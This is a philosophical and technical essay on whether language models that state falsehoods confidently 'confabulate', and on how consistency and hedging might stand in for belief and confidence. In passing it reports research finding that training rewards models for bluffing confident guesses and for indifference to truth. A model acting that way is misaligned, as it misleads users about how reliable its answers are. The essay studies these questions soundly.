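# Consistency, Hedging and the Question of Belief When Language Models Confabulate

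## The conditions for human confabulation and their proposed counterparts in models

In neurology and psychiatry, confabulation is an ill-grounded claim that a person makes sincerely and with confidence. Researchers also apply the word to large language models when a model produces a false statement in a confident tone. A patient who confabulates believes what she says, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model believes anything. Applying the clinical definition to models therefore requires an observable substitute for belief, and several researchers have looked for one in features of the model's output.

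*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after a brain aneurysm burst. She was convinced that she worked at the clinic, and she repeatedly walked out of her therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

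Neither the psychiatrist nor the model expressed any doubt, but the psychiatrist kept to one story and acted on it, while the model gave a new date each time. How much that difference matters depends on what confabulation requires.

### Hirstein's six conditions

An influential definition comes from the philosopher William Hirstein, who developed it in his book *Brain Fiction*. Hirstein, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later collection on the subject, restates it. A person confabulates that p, where p stands for any statement, if and only if:

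1. she claims that p;
2. she believes that p;
3. her thought that p is ill-grounded;
4. she does not know that it is ill-grounded;
5. she should know that it is ill-grounded;
6. she is confident that p.

Hirstein counts drawing and pointing, as well as speech, as ways of claiming something, because researchers have described patients as confabulating when they added features to a drawing they were reproducing from memory.

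The belief condition requires a confabulator to be sincere. In Hirstein's example, a man who retired from office work twenty years ago is asked what he did yesterday, and he answers that he was at the office doing the year-end inventory. A second man might give the same answer in the same tone because he needs an alibi. Neither answer has a proper basis, and a reader could not tell the two men apart from a transcript. Only the first man believes what he says, so he is confabulating and the second is lying. Patients with memory disorders have a motive to lie, which is to appear healthy, but according to Hirstein, the researchers who study them agree that they are not lying.

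A shorter definition of confabulation, "honest lying", requires only that the speaker say something false without intending to deceive. This is too broad, because it also covers false statements made in jokes, irony and stories, as well as ordinary mistakes. Requiring the speaker to believe the claim excludes jokes, irony and stories, and the remaining conditions exclude ordinary mistakes.

In Hirstein's theory, ill-groundedness and the failure to notice it correspond to two separate faults. A damaged memory or perceptual system produces a bad thought, and a damaged checking system lets it pass. The requirement that the person *should* know her claim is ill-grounded adds a norm. She would not make the claim if her checking processes worked properly. Confidence is more than belief, since someone can believe that a shop closes at six and still phone to make sure. Hirstein's patients speak with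 "serene and complete certainty".

The list does not require a confabulation to be false, although an older definition treated confabulations as false reports about memories. Hirstein objects to that definition with the example of a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, who correctly answers "Tuesday" when asked what day it is, after getting the same question wrong the previous four times. Whatever produced the four wrong answers presumably produced the right one too, so it would be arbitrary to say that his condition was absent the one time he happened to be right. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) adds the example of a hypochondriac who seems to remember, on little or no evidence, having had thyroid cancer. He did have it, but nobody ever detected it.

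Bernecker agrees that falsity is the wrong test for confabulation, but he also rejects ill-groundedness. A confabulation can fit well with everything else the patient believes, and some philosophers hold that such a fit justifies a belief, which would make the confabulation well grounded. Genuine memories can also lose their justification. In Bernecker's example, Jill correctly remembers that John F. Kennedy died in 1963, but her friends play a trick on her with plausible evidence that he died in 1964. She still remembers the right year but can no longer justify believing it. Bernecker's own test for confabulation is the lack of a suitable causal link to an earlier experience.

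Bernecker also objects to two of Hirstein's other conditions. A person who suspects, for no good reason, that her thought is ill-grounded does not *know* that it is, so she meets Hirstein's fourth condition, though she is hardly innocent. Bernecker would require that she not even have a justified belief that her thought is ill-grounded. He also thinks it too strict to require that she should know this, and cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Their participants chose among identical pairs of tights, tended to take the pair on the far right, and explained the choice by the knit or the sheerness. Introspection could not have revealed the effect of position to them, so it is odd to say that they should have known.

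None of these objections touches belief or confidence, and those are the conditions that cause the most trouble for language models.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to rank which tokens are most likely to follow a given sequence, as Pantsar and Fabry explain in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (2024). When someone uses the model, it receives a prompt, which is the text it has to continue, including the user's question and any instructions. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

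The software usually samples each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. If the model gives token *i* the score *z_i*, the software makes that token's probability proportional to exp(*z_i*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If a model gives three candidate dates the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at *T* = 1, its answers will differ when the question is repeated several times. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. As *T* approaches zero, the software picks the first date almost every time. What the model has learned is the same in all these cases, so the same model can give varying or constant answers depending on the temperature the experimenter sets.

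Pretraining alone is enough to produce invented facts. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often a pretrained model gives false answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The rate should be at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should give false answers to at least about 20 percent of birthday questions.

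Developers then adjust the model in post-training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of responses that human raters prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise refusals and hedging, so the method favours a cooperative, confident manner even when the model lacks knowledge. Kalai and colleagues point to the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. On both accounts, models are rewarded for sounding confident regardless of how sure they are.

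### The substitution

The proposal for carrying Hirstein's definition over to models replaces two of the six conditions:

- "believes that p" becomes "outputs p consistently";
- "is confident that p" becomes "outputs p without hedging".

Each replacement is a behavioural counterpart, which substitutes an observable feature of output for a mental state. Claiming poses no problem because a model's output can serve as the claim, and an investigator can examine the claim's basis from outside. The proposal offers no counterpart for the two conditions about what the speaker knows, and ought to know, about her own grounds. It therefore covers only some of the human conditions, even if both replacements succeed.

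"Consistently" has to be defined before anyone can measure it. It may mean repeat consistency, where the model gives answers with the same meaning when the question is sampled again or reworded. It may also mean coherence, where an answer agrees with the model's other answers, its probability judgements and its decisions. The psychiatrist in Schnider's clinic showed some of both, since she kept to her story and left the room because of it. The current substitution covers only repetition, and an experimenter still has to specify which rewordings count, what temperature to use and what share of the answers must agree.

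A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment, such as "probably" or "I think". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that membership in a category is often a matter of degree and that hedges make it fuzzier or less fuzzy. Bruce Fraser later stressed that speakers use hedges to show how far they commit themselves to the truth of a statement. A speaker's private certainty may be higher or lower than the commitment she expresses.

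In the birthday case, DeepSeek-V3 gave each date without hedging, so it met the proposed counterpart of confidence. But it never gave the same date twice, so it did not meet the counterpart of belief. If consistency is the right substitute for belief, one of the best-known recent examples of a model inventing a fact is not a confabulation.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, offer a definition that is close to the substitution but leads to a different conclusion. They call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They then ask a model the same question repeatedly, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding hints. If the original answer is wrong but some variant produces the correct one, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If no variant produces the correct answer, the error is a confabulation,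 provided the model never expresses uncertainty. If it expresses uncertainty at least once, they classify the case separately and do not count it as a hallucination, their general term for confident errors.

Under this definition, the model must be wrong every time, but its wrong answers can differ. Three different false birthdays qualify, provided that no rewording of the question yields the true date or an admission of ignorance. Consistent error is a sign that the model lacks the information or cannot retrieve it, but a counterpart to belief would require the model to output one particular p consistently.

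Kim and colleagues also make correctness decisive, which raises the same problem as the patient who guessed Tuesday and happened to be right. On their definition, one right answer among the variants is enough to show that the model could reach the relevant knowledge, but that answer may be a lucky guess. If a model guessed birthdays evenly and independently across the calendar, ten variants would produce the true date by luck for about 3 percent of people, and 450 variants (30 paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings) would do so for about 71 percent. Actual guesses cluster far more, and the team recommends only about ten paraphrases at a low temperature, so the practical effect is probably small for questions with many possible answers. It could be large for yes-or-no questions.

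The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines confabulation without reference to belief. In the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), confabulation is the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. This definition still requires confident delivery and again requires falsity, but it drops sincerity and any condition on what the speaker knows. That suits a document that lists risks, because a doctor who relies on a false summary of a patient's records comes to the same harm whatever was going on inside the system.

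NIST's account also conflicts with the substitution over self-contradiction. NIST counts as confabulation any output that contradicts what the model said earlier in the same context. Under the substitution, such a contradiction is a reason to deny that the model believes p, and so a reason not to call the output confabulation. According to a footnote in the NIST document, some commenters complained that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. The same complaint would apply to "confabulation" if NIST had kept the clinical meaning.

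### Three readings of the substitution

People who replace belief with consistent output may mean quite different things by it.

An identity reading treats the counterpart as the mental state itself, so that for a model, believing p is just outputting p consistently. This fails as a general account of belief, because a man giving a false alibi can repeat it to every officer who asks, without hedging, and still not believe it. A defender has to explain why the account should hold for models when it does not hold for people, and whether any explanation works depends on the theory of belief one starts from.

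A more modest reading treats consistent output as evidence of belief, though evidence that can mislead. Its strength depends on the probability of consistent output if the model believes p, divided by the probability if it does not. At a temperature near zero, the same prompt produces the same answer in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and repetition is almost no evidence of belief. Consistency is useful evidence only when the answer had a chance to change, as when researchers reword the question or sample at a higher temperature.

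*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates a model's "intrinsic" confidence from how often repeated samples contradict an answer, and separately scores how decisive the wording sounds. "1961" and "I think he was born in 1961" count as agreeing, but the first is more decisive. The birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave would score low on intrinsic confidence and high on decisiveness, so an unhedged date from that model is poor evidence that it is certain.

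The evidence reading has other rivals besides lying. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in a written exam, giving plausible and specific answers in which they have little confidence. A bluffing student is not a liar in the ordinary sense, but he is not a confabulator either, since he lacks a confabulator's certainty and probably the belief. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) considers the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of speech produced with indifference to truth, and finds that reinforcement learning from human feedback is associated with more of it. Because bluffing and indifference would also produce unhedged text, the absence of a hedge is no reason to favour belief over them. An experimenter would need a test on which belief would give a different result from either.

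On a replacement reading, consistency and the absence of hedges replace belief as the basis for sorting outputs, and the question is whether the sorting is useful. Kim and colleagues call their labels "diagnostics, not intrinsic model properties" and defend them on practical grounds. About ten paraphrases are enough for the labels to stabilize, and methods for correcting errors work far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. *The Character of Confabulation* takes a similar approach, turning three behavioural features from Michael Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease into computable measurements. These are meant to distinguish, for instance, a model that refuses two-thirds of questions from one that fabricates answers to two-thirds of them, which an accuracy score alone cannot do.

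*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) is similarly careful. It notes that confabulating patients genuinely believe their explanations, but says only that models' output may show a "structural analog", meaning plausible explanations with no connection to the processes that produced the result. Such an analogy requires only that the parts of each case relate to each other in similar ways, so it can hold even if models do not believe their explanations.

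The replacement reading is the easiest to defend, but it drops the belief condition that Hirstein's definition uses to exclude liars. A model deliberately trained to repeat a falsehood would then receive the same label as one with a gap in its training data. The label therefore does not support the claim that a model's errors are honest.

*Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) studies prompts that refer to a nonexistent section, and suggests that models "may honestly believe" the section exists because they respond as the instruction asks. A system trained to follow instructions would respond the same way even if it had no belief about whether the section exists.

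In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) similarly treat repeated text as evidence of belief. They analysed records of agents that used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to attempt household tasks in a simulated environment. After each failure the agent wrote a note on what went wrong, and it read its notes before the next attempt. In one case the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave. They call this memory confabulation and define it as persistent "false beliefs" in the agent's memory. To detect it, they compute the share of notes after the first that are near-copies of an earlier one, meaning a text similarity of at least 0.85. The share was at least half in 16 of the 50 environments where the agent had written notes, and none of the 121 notes from those 16 named the right object.

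The agent's pursuit of the wrong task is better evidence of something like belief than repetition is, because the prompt for each new note includes the old ones, and a system that continues text tends to produce more of the same. When Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments with a newer model, GPT-4o mini, every note named the right object. Yet the average share of near-copies, which was supposed to detect false content, fell only from 0.64 to 0.53.

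## What consistency shows under different theories of belief

The example of the man with the false alibi shows that human belief involves more than repetition, but philosophers disagree about what else it involves. Some look only at how a believer behaves and would behave, while others require a particular kind of internal state. The same consistent answers from a language model therefore count for more under some theories than under others.

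### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A dispositionalist holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as people who believe it typically do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. An extravert tends to behave and feel as extraverts do, however her brain works. Similarly, a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them and think less of a friend's taste if he buys a pair. These dispositions show only when nothing interferes, so she may keep quiet if the friend is proud of his dungarees.

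On this view, giving consistent answers is part of having the belief. The man with the alibi has that part but lacks most of the others. For instance, if he says he was at a restaurant, he will not go back there to look for witnesses.

Schwitzgebel's own theory also counts conscious experiences, such as surprise or revulsion, among the relevant dispositions. Because it may remain unclear whether AI systems are conscious, he coins the term "belief*" for a state that requires only the behavioural part. A language model has a belief* that p if, roughly:

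1. it consistently outputs p, or text to the same effect, when someone asks about p directly;
2. it frequently outputs p when p is relevant to something else it is writing;
3. it rarely denies p or what plainly follows from p, and rarely professes ignorance about p;
4. it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from p and its other beliefs* when they matter to its answer;
5. these tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence against p appears.

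Repeat consistency covers the first condition and part of the third. Suppose a model always answered "3 July" when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. An experimenter could test the other conditions by asking for his star sign, or whether his birthday falls in winter. If the model answered "Libra" rather than "Cancer", its date would be little more than a fixed response to one question.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It was right only some of the time, and one reply began with iron and ended with cobalt, the correct answer. He concluded that the models of the time did not generally meet his conditions, although they came close for common knowledge such as the capital of France. Those models are now well behind the best ones. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable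 models, unlike early ones, are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well. A sceptic could accept this and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Belief as the best interpretation of behaviour

Interpretationism, associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, also starts from behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, on this view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that an observer can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote in 1981 that if this kind of interpretation predicts a system's behaviour well, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

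An interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together, so a consistent answer alone is weak evidence of what the speaker believes. The man with the alibi might believe he was at the restaurant and want to tell the truth, or he might know he was elsewhere and want to avoid arrest. Only in the second case would we expect him to change his story when the police produce a video. Similarly, a model that always answers "3 July" might believe the date, or it might have no view about the date and produce whatever tends to satisfy users. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change the incentives, for example by penalizing a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance.

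Any series of answers will fit some set of beliefs if the interpreter is free to add enough of them. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave would fit a model whose belief changed before each reply. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman limit this freedom by looking for coherent and relatively simple sets of beliefs and desires that predict behaviour successfully. Consistent answers help a model meet that standard because they make a simple interpretation possible.

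*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies interpretationism to models that use names to refer to new things. It argues that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than the details of the models' implementation do. This supports attributing beliefs to models only for someone who already thinks interpretationism has some chance of being true.

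### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block published a thought experiment that challenges any theory on which behaviour alone determines whether something has beliefs. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe it in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a machine contains a database of all possible exchanges. When a user types something, the machine finds the matching entry and returns the stored reply. It can hold an intelligent conversation this way, and Block offered it as a counterexample to the Turing test, in which intelligence is judged by conversation.

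The builders of such a machine could make it perfectly consistent by entering the same birthday under every wording of the question, along with the matching star sign and age. It would then satisfy the behavioural conditions for believing that Kalai was born on that date, even though it only looks up strings.

A functionalist can deny that the machine believes anything. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, which includes what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it helps to produce. When a person believes that a friend was born on 3 July, that one state helps to explain both what she says about his age and when she buys him a present. The machine's table has a separate entry for each answer, and changing one leaves the others as they were, so no single state has the causal role of the belief. But a functionalist who gives this reply has to look inside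 a system before concluding that it has beliefs.

An interpretationist can instead accept that the machine believes. Schwitzgebel points out that, on theories of this kind, even a solid piece of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like a person who finds them hideous. He adds that such an object is presumably physically impossible.

Block's machine could not be built in practice. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 different conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any real machine would need a more compact way to produce the same behaviour, so flexible and consistent conversation is still evidence of organised internal processing. Behaviour can therefore still serve as a practical test for belief, but this does not answer Block's objection to behavioural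 definitions, because a definition must also cover conceivable machines that no one could build.

Language models are not lookup tables. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited and they produce text that was not in their training data. A model could still behave like a lookup table on one question. If a sentence appeared very often in training, the model might reproduce it every time without using its content anywhere else. Repeating the question would not distinguish this model from one that does use the content elsewhere.

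### Belief as an internal representation

Representationalists hold that belief requires a suitable internal state. In Jerry Fodor's version, to believe that p is to have an internal state with the content p and the causal powers that everyday psychology attributes to beliefs. On this theory, consistent output can be evidence of belief but cannot constitute it. It is evidence to the extent that such a state explains the output better than the alternatives do.

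Beckmann and Butlin illustrate the difference with a user who tells a model something about herself, which the model mentions later in the conversation. An interpretationist might say that something in the system formed a belief and used it. A representationalist might agree, but would also look for a representation of that information and check that it helped produce the later text.

Representation is not enough for belief either, since a person can represent rain while hoping for it or imagining it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal states that carry information about the world and affect their outputs. But nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have these inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can form plans, but it is unclear whether their outputs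 are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set out four standards for calling an internal state a belief-like representation, which Millière and Buckner summarise:

- accuracy: the representation should track the truth;
- coherence: it should be logically and semantically consistent;
- uniformity: the same method of decoding it should work across different subjects;
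- use: the model should rely on it when producing output.

Asking a model one question a hundred times reveals almost nothing about whether it meets these standards. Even testing for coherence requires comparing how the model represents different statements, such as a claim and its negation. A model can meet the accuracy standard and still confabulate, because its representations can be accurate overall but wrong in a particular case.

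A harder problem for models is how they could be in error. Millière and Buckner explain that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong, and that many theories account for this in terms of what the state has the function of representing. If training gives a model's internal states only the function of predicting text, "born on 3 July" might be a perfectly good prediction of how a biography would continue. The state would then have fulfilled its function, and the model would have no false belief about Kalai. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences can give states the function of representing the world, because it selects them partly for their contribution to factual accuracy. Whether a model can have false beliefs about the world may therefore depend on how its developers trained it.

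### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the models we talk to have "quasi-beliefs", a term researchers can use before choosing a theory of belief. A system quasi-believes that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief. A representationalist can therefore accept that a model quasi-believes p and still deny that it believes p.

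Quasi-belief, like belief, can be used to predict and explain what a system does. If a coding model quasi-believes that a file is missing and quasi-desires to finish the program, we can expect it to create the file. Quasi-belief also preserves part of the distinction between confabulating and lying, because the interpretation has to fit all of the system's behaviour. If a model repeats a falsehood to some users but relies on the truth when it plans its own work, the best interpretation may be that it quasi-believes the truth, which we would miss if we considered only what it repeats.

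Chalmers argues that models can have quasi-beliefs even if their answers are somewhat unstable, because "a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to get a grip". He accepts that they will lack quasi-beliefs in areas where their answers conflict too much. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore quasi-believe that Paris is the capital of France but have no quasi-belief about Kalai's birthday.

The proposal leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief, and so whether a model can meet Hirstein's second condition. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks philosophers will eventually have to settle this. He observes that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would count as quasi-desiring to know more about its users, although a modern model seems different in kind. Such a low threshold is acceptable for a term meant to postpone the question, but it means that a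 quasi-belief is only weak evidence of a belief.

### Keeling and Street on degrees of belief

Researchers often report how confident a model is as well as what it believes. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, they may say that it is about 95 percent confident. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) asks whether researchers mean these statements literally, whether models have credences at all, and whether the tests would detect them.

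They argue that researchers generally intend statements about a model's confidence literally. Researchers attribute confidence to models in claims about films, history and much else, so "the model is 95 percent confident" does not seem to be just shorthand for the probability of a token. Some researchers also seem to want more than useful numbers, such as having 80 percent of the claims to which a model assigns 80 percent turn out to be true. They worry that a model could achieve this by imitating a well-calibrated person, which makes sense as a worry only if the model might have its own level of confidence that the imitation misrepresents. If the statements are literal, they are false unless models have credences.

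Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have credences. They take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, and they set aside models' self-reports because models learn to mimic human language. The more promising argument is that credences might best explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has internal states corresponding to degrees of confidence about where things are. But statistical patterns in language might also explain this ability.

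Classifiers trained on models' internal activity can predict better than chance whether statements are true. This suggests that models contain information about which statements are true, but that information need not be a belief. Keeling and Street point out that the classifiers would also succeed if models had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even if the classifiers detect a belief-like state, that state might not come in degrees, as a credence must.

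Keeling and Street then consider whether the tests would work if models did have credences. A model's answer about its confidence is randomly sampled, so a single report depends partly on chance. The results of asking many times also depend on the experimenter's settings. These include temperature and top-p sampling, which limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With p close to zero, nearly all the answers will be the same, whatever the model's credence. They suggest using a temperature of 1 and a p of 1, which leave the model's learned probabilities unchanged. This removes the distortion, but they still find no explanation of why the share of matching answers should track the model's confidence.

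Reading a credence directly from token probabilities is harder than it looks. Suppose someone asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.10 and "Probably" 0.12, with the remaining 0.08 on irrelevant words. If the credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.60. Adding "Sure", which means the same here, makes it 0.70. One could also leave out the irrelevant words and compare only the affirmative and negative answers:

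credence = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)] = 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875

where P(yes) and P(no) include all words with the same meaning. But this calculation ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine the uncertainty in that word with the probability of producing it. Rewording the question can change all of these numbers as well.

An account linking answers to credences is most needed if a credence is a hidden state that causes the answers. A dispositionalist needs one less, because she regards a strong tendency to answer "Fincher" as part of being confident that he directed the film, though she would also expect the model to rely on that answer elsewhere. Her difficulty is deciding whose dispositions to measure, because the same trained network has different tendencies at different sampling temperatures.

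### Shanahan's objection and the replies

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan warns that as models get better at mimicking human language, people more readily describe them as knowing and believing things, and he recommends that people keep reminding themselves how the systems work. His objection applies most strongly to the bare model, the trained network without the chat software, tools or sensors that developers may add. If it completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", it has supplied the words likely to come next in human writing. For Shanahan, belief in the full sense also requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood and to revise one's views in light of evidence from the world. A bare model has no such contact with the world, so a thousand identical completions would show only that its prediction about text is stable.

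In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) answer two common arguments against attributing minds to models. One argument is that a model only predicts the next token, so we need not mention beliefs. They reply that the two explanations may be compatible, just as explaining someone's action by her neurons can be compatible with explaining it by her reasons. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also a task in logic. And since any output is consistent with next-token prediction, knowing that a particular model predicts tokens does not help anyone forecast what it will do.

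This reply answers the claim that models cannot have beliefs because they predict text. It does not show that they have the contact with the world that Shanahan asks for, although a system that can search for evidence and correct itself comes closer than a model alone. Grzankowski and colleagues also accept that facts about training sometimes undercut a mental explanation. When a model reports a conscious experience, for example, the many similar reports in its training data may fully explain the output. The same could be true of a confident tone, since developers' training methods reward it.

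The other argument they discuss is that a model that solves one version of a problem but fails on a trivial variation may never have had the relevant ability. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such failures can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they process chunks of text instead of individual letters. People also make systematic errors. After studying a list that includes "bed", "rest" and "dream", many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs.

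That defence concerns whether models have beliefs at all. Showing that a model holds a particular belief takes more specific evidence. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave count against its believing any one of them, but they don't show that it has no beliefs.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest view. If a model has internal states that meet Fodor's conditions, they would say that it has "F-beliefs", which are genuine mental states even if human belief involves more. Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a much stronger view in *Going Whole Hog*. As Millière and Buckner summarise their argument, chatbots observably answer questions, and answering a question makes sense only as part of a whole network of beliefs and intentions. But a student who bluffs in an exam also answers the question, and he does so without believing his answer, though he must have some beliefs, perhaps about what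 the examiner wants. So even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that a model believes a particular claim it makes.

### Which entity has the belief

Anyone testing for consistency assumes that the answers they compare come from the same potential believer. This is rarely in doubt with a person, but a single trained model can take part in a huge number of conversations at once and play many characters. Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for the entity that might have a mind, and a different set of outputs would have to agree for each one.

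| Possible bearer of the belief | Outputs that should agree |
|---|---|
| The trained model | Answers in all conversations and all roles |
| A virtual instance: one model running in one conversation | Answers in that conversation from that model |
| A thread: one conversation, even if the service switches models | Answers throughout the conversation |
| A persona across conversations | Answers given in that character anywhere |
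| A persona within one conversation | Answers given in that character in that conversation |

The hardware is a poor candidate because a service may process successive parts of one conversation in different data centres, and one chip may handle several conversations in parallel. Chalmers also rejects the trained model, partly because it behaves so differently across contexts, and favours the thread. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because a new model that takes over a conversation receives the text but not the internal states its predecessor built up. The new model could get a false birthday from the transcript without whatever led the first model to give it.

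The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything that could hold a belief lasts through a conversation. He argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of the model's processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that stored results from the processing of earlier tokens also connect the steps. They count 64,000 such connections feeding into the prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models. Some of the stored states resemble plans. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line.

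If beliefs belong to virtual instances or threads, repeated sampling can still be evidence about what an instance believed before it answered. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 gave its three dates in three separate conversations. The dates would then come from three possible believers, so they would not show that any one of them was inconsistent. But the three instances had the same weights and prompt, so apart from tiny numerical differences they were in the same state until the software sampled different tokens. They could not already have held three different beliefs about the birthday. If any of them came to believe its date, it did so only after random sampling had begun to produce the answer. The claim would then have produced the belief, whereas a confabulating patient's claim is supposed to express a belief she already has.

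Fresh conversations therefore remain a useful test of what an instance believed before it answered. To find out whether it held a belief afterwards, an experimenter has to continue the same conversation. But the model then reads its own first answer, so later agreement may come from copying.

Personas complicate the choice of questions. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train chatbots to be. They cite evidence that a model's internal marker of truth and falsehood can shift with the persona it adopts, which suggests that some beliefs might belong to the persona. If so, a model asked to speak as a conspiracy theorist could contradict the assistant's answer, and this would count against a belief of the trained model as a whole but not against the assistant's belief. Rewording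 a question can also change the persona, for example if one version reads like an exam question and another like a post on a conspiracy forum. Experimenters who compare answers across rewordings therefore need to check that the persona has stayed the same.

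## Getting the same answer again

Once an experimenter has decided whose answers to compare, she has to measure how well differently worded replies agree, and her method affects how consistent the model appears. The word "confabulation" is another difficulty, because some researchers use it for wrong answers that vary and others for errors that persist.

### How to measure repeat consistency

A full measurement has four steps:

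1. Sample the model's answer several times, in separate conversations and at a temperature that lets the answer change.
2. Reword the question, or change another detail that should not matter, and sample again.
3. Group the answers by meaning.
4. Compute how far they agree.

Some studies sample several answers to the same question without rewording it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, kept the prompt fixed and changed only the random numbers used to select the tokens. They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and one more at 0.1, which they took as the model's best answer and graded.

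They grouped answers that entailed each other. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" belong together because each implies the other. The test takes the question into account, so "Paris" alone joins the same group if the question was about the capital of France. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged whether answers entailed each other. Each new answer was compared with the first member of existing groups, and started a new group if none matched.

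This rule can separate answers that do not conflict. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The year does not imply the full date, so the method put the two answers in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. This is the wrong result for a test of belief, since a person who believes the full date may well mention only the year.

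The last step is to turn the groups into a number. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Here x is the prompt, c is a group of answers with the same meaning, P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer falls in that group, and the sum runs over all the groups. An experimenter who can see the token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of each answer, then add the probabilities of the answers in each group. An experimenter who can see only the text can use the share of samples in each group, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

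Suppose an experimenter draws ten answers. If nine have one meaning and the tenth has another, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33 nats. If the answers split six to four between two meanings, it is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If all ten differ in meaning, each has a share of 0.1, and the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30.

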